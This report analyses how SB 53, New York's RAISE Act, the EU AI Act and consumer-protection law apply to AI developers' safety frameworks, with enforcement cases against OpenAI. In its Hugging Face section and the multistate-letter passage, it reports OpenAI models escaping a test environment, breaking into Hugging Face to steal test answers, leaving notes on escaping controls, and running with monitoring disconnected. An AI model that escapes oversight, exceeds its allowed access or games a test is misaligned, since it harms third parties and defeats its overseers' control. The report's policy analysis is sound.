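*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, read the same documents and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous". The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

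OpenAI was open about its interpretation, which has some logic, since a model that can break into computers but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to sabotage its developer. But OpenAI explained the interpretation only on the day it released a model whose release depended on it. The US testers' observation also counts against OpenAI, although it doesn't prove the model was autonomous, because people had set up the tasks and may have guided the work.

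SB 53's good-faith exception might not have protected OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework. If a court had preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have broken the law through an honest mistake, and its honesty would mainly have affected the size of the penalty. OpenAI could have argued that its note was a published change to the framework, but it described the note as explaining what the existing text had always meant.

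Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, it had announced no action on the complaint. The Midas Project couldn't take the case to court because SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek these penalties. Without a ruling, other developers don't know whether they can rely on their own reading of an unclear framework.

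### The Hugging Face attack

The dispute returned in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reportedly worked on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now that the models clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI could no longer use its February reading to excuse going without them.

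Several experts went further and told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the "Critical" level, which should have halted their development. Johnston agreed that this was the plain reading, but noted that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that it was unclear whether the flaws the models exploited were severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating, but said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review. In September, OpenAI applied the Critical rating to a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

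SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. California said the attack didn't meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack counts only if it causes catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The legislature seems to have had a much worse accident in mind. A developer could therefore lose control of hundreds of AI agents for more than two days and have no duty under this law to report it.

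### A company can lawfully weaken its own framework

SB 53 allows a large developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and gives an honest reason. Johnston said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be truthful about it. The state can punish a company for ignoring a safeguard it promised, but not if the company openly dropped the promise a month earlier. If Anthropic's old commitment to pause had been in its legally required framework, SB 53 would have allowed the company to remove it in February 2026.

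A company can't drop everything from its framework, which must still cover all ten subjects. But a brief description of weak safeguards might satisfy that requirement, and an ambitious framework creates more legal risk than a modest one. This gives lawyers a reason to move demanding promises into separate voluntary documents.

Defenders of the law think this freedom is worth its drawbacks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, and that acting too early could lock in bad ones. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence about risks and lets officials check their claims, which should help legislators write better laws later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed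 rules can. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but supporters of stricter regulation have made the same argument.

The argument is convincing for a law's first year or two. Companies would probably have written worse frameworks if every sentence had bound them permanently. But the approach depends on the state checking what companies publish, and California's only known test in the first ten months, the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, produced no public answer. In January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing summaries of safety incidents, and the attorney general must begin issuing summaries of whistleblowers' disclosures (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Both will be anonymised, so readers may learn that a company broke its framework but not which company it was.

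### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. A specialist office may notice a weakened framework sooner than an attorney general who also handles crime, housing and pollution.

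The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale accidents and loss of control. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

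A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office unredacted copies of it and of each update within five working days of completion. They must also report on a model's risks before putting it on the market and, with some exceptions, have independent outsiders evaluate it.

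A developer that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice must still comply with the AI Act, which is the Act's main advantage over SB 53. A signatory can rewrite its framework and explain why, but it may still be breaking the law if the new version no longer reduces serious risks adequately. The Commission can demand documents, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model. But what counts as adequate is open to dispute, and the AI Office has to judge models that their developers understand far better than it does.

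In the United States, federal law could override the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt at a ban that November. The next month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. California's SB 53 was still in force in December 2026, when the state's legislators proposed to strengthen it.

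### When a broken promise counts as deception

Consumer protection law can apply to a promise that isn't in any legally required framework. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Breaking a promise doesn't automatically meet this test. If a company honestly planned to test every model, said so and later changed its mind, the statement was true when the company made it. The company faces much more legal risk if it leaves the promise on its website after stopping the tests, because customers are still reading something false. Deception law therefore works better against a company that stops keeping a commitment without saying so than against one that openly amends it.

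The requirement that a promise matter to consumers' choices is harder to meet. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team may have mattered a great deal to the researchers it hired, but few people choose a chatbot because of it. Google's ethics board would raise the same problem. But a hospital choosing software that handles patient records might care very much about a promise never to link those records to Google accounts.

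The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and in 2012 obtained an order that required the company to keep them but imposed no fine. The order was binding, so the FTC could enforce it when it later found that Facebook had violated it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year.

The FTC began examining AI developers in 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the FTC's inquiry as one of several that intensified that autumn, as companies were starting to adopt the White House's voluntary safety accord. The commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety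 incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

With a subpoena, the FTC can obtain internal messages that no outside researcher could see, including any that show what managers knew when they published a safety claim. A subpoena isn't an accusation, and the FTC had not publicly charged either company by early December.

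#### State lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. Four of the suit's ten counts allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The case is about harm to ChatGPT's users and the collection of children's data, so it tests OpenAI's statements to customers about a product more than its promises about governance.

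In August, a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, saying that the company might have violated consumer protection law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The letter listed press reports of earlier warning signs. One AI agent had apparently left notes for later versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

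California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*).

Bonta's deception claim is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its public assurances. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

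If Bonta can prove that OpenAI gave those assurances, they are specific enough for a court to check whether OpenAI maintained constant oversight. OpenAI could argue that it monitored the tests but the monitoring failed, or that ordinary ChatGPT users didn't care how it ran internal experiments. The court has not yet decided any of these questions.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, but neither SB 53 nor the law on charities. This choice makes sense because a public nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so Bonta could win even if OpenAI had never published a framework. The unfair competition law also lets the state treat a violation of another statute, such as SB 53, as an unlawful business practice. It allows a judge to order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks its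 framework.

### How the penalties compare with revenue

The next table compares the largest penalties with Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $127,000 a minute.

| Law | Largest penalty | Compared with Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | About 24 minutes |
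| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |
| California's unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | Depends on the number of violations |
| Florida's deceptive practices law | $10,000 per violation | Depends on the number of violations |
| FTC Act | Usually no fine for a first deception; more than $50,000 for each violation of an order | Depends on the number of violations |

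The Florida figure is the amount the state is seeking, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

SB 53 has the lowest maximum penalty of the three AI laws. At $1 million per violation, it is only 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a developer that barely exceeds the $500 million threshold, so it adds almost nothing to the legal cost of a breach in the inequality for keeping promises. Ten violations would cost at most $10 million, still far less than a leading developer might lose by delaying a model.

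The older consumer laws have smaller penalties per violation but can produce much larger totals, because a court may count every misleading advertisement, or every person who saw one, as a separate violation. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson this way for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. Judges usually award much less than the maximum, and proving that a million people saw a statement about internal testing would be difficult.

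The European limit is the only one of these that rises automatically with a company's revenue. For Alphabet, whose revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, 3% would be about $10.5 billion. A fine that large could change a launch decision if managers believed the Commission would impose it.

### Bills for evaluators inside the companies

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would go well beyond SB 53. The first, AB 1, would place "embedded evaluators" in AI companies and strengthen enforcement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. It would also cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under SB 53, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Bonta's department is a co-sponsor.

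The Midas Project had to base its GPT-5.3-Codex complaint on published documents, a weakness that evaluators inside the company would address. Before the release, they could have inspected the safeguards and asked staff what the framework meant. Evaluators could still become too friendly with the company, especially if it chose or paid them. And if they only checked whether the company followed its framework, the company could weaken the framework and then pass every inspection.

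The second bill, SB 27, would address that problem by setting limits that a company can't rewrite. It would cap the share of computing power that developers may use for AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in AI research. The state could also limit how fast AI capabilities advance. In November, Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day delay on using new models in AI research. Under SB 27, it couldn't choose to drop such a delay.

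Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27. He reports that an OpenAI employee who liked AB 1 was worried about the computing caps. A badly chosen cap could slow useful safety research along with dangerous work, and the state would need enough expertise to adjust the cap as the technology changed.

Both bills may change before a vote, as SB 53 did when it lost its requirement for outside audits. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the audits would have checked each year whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.
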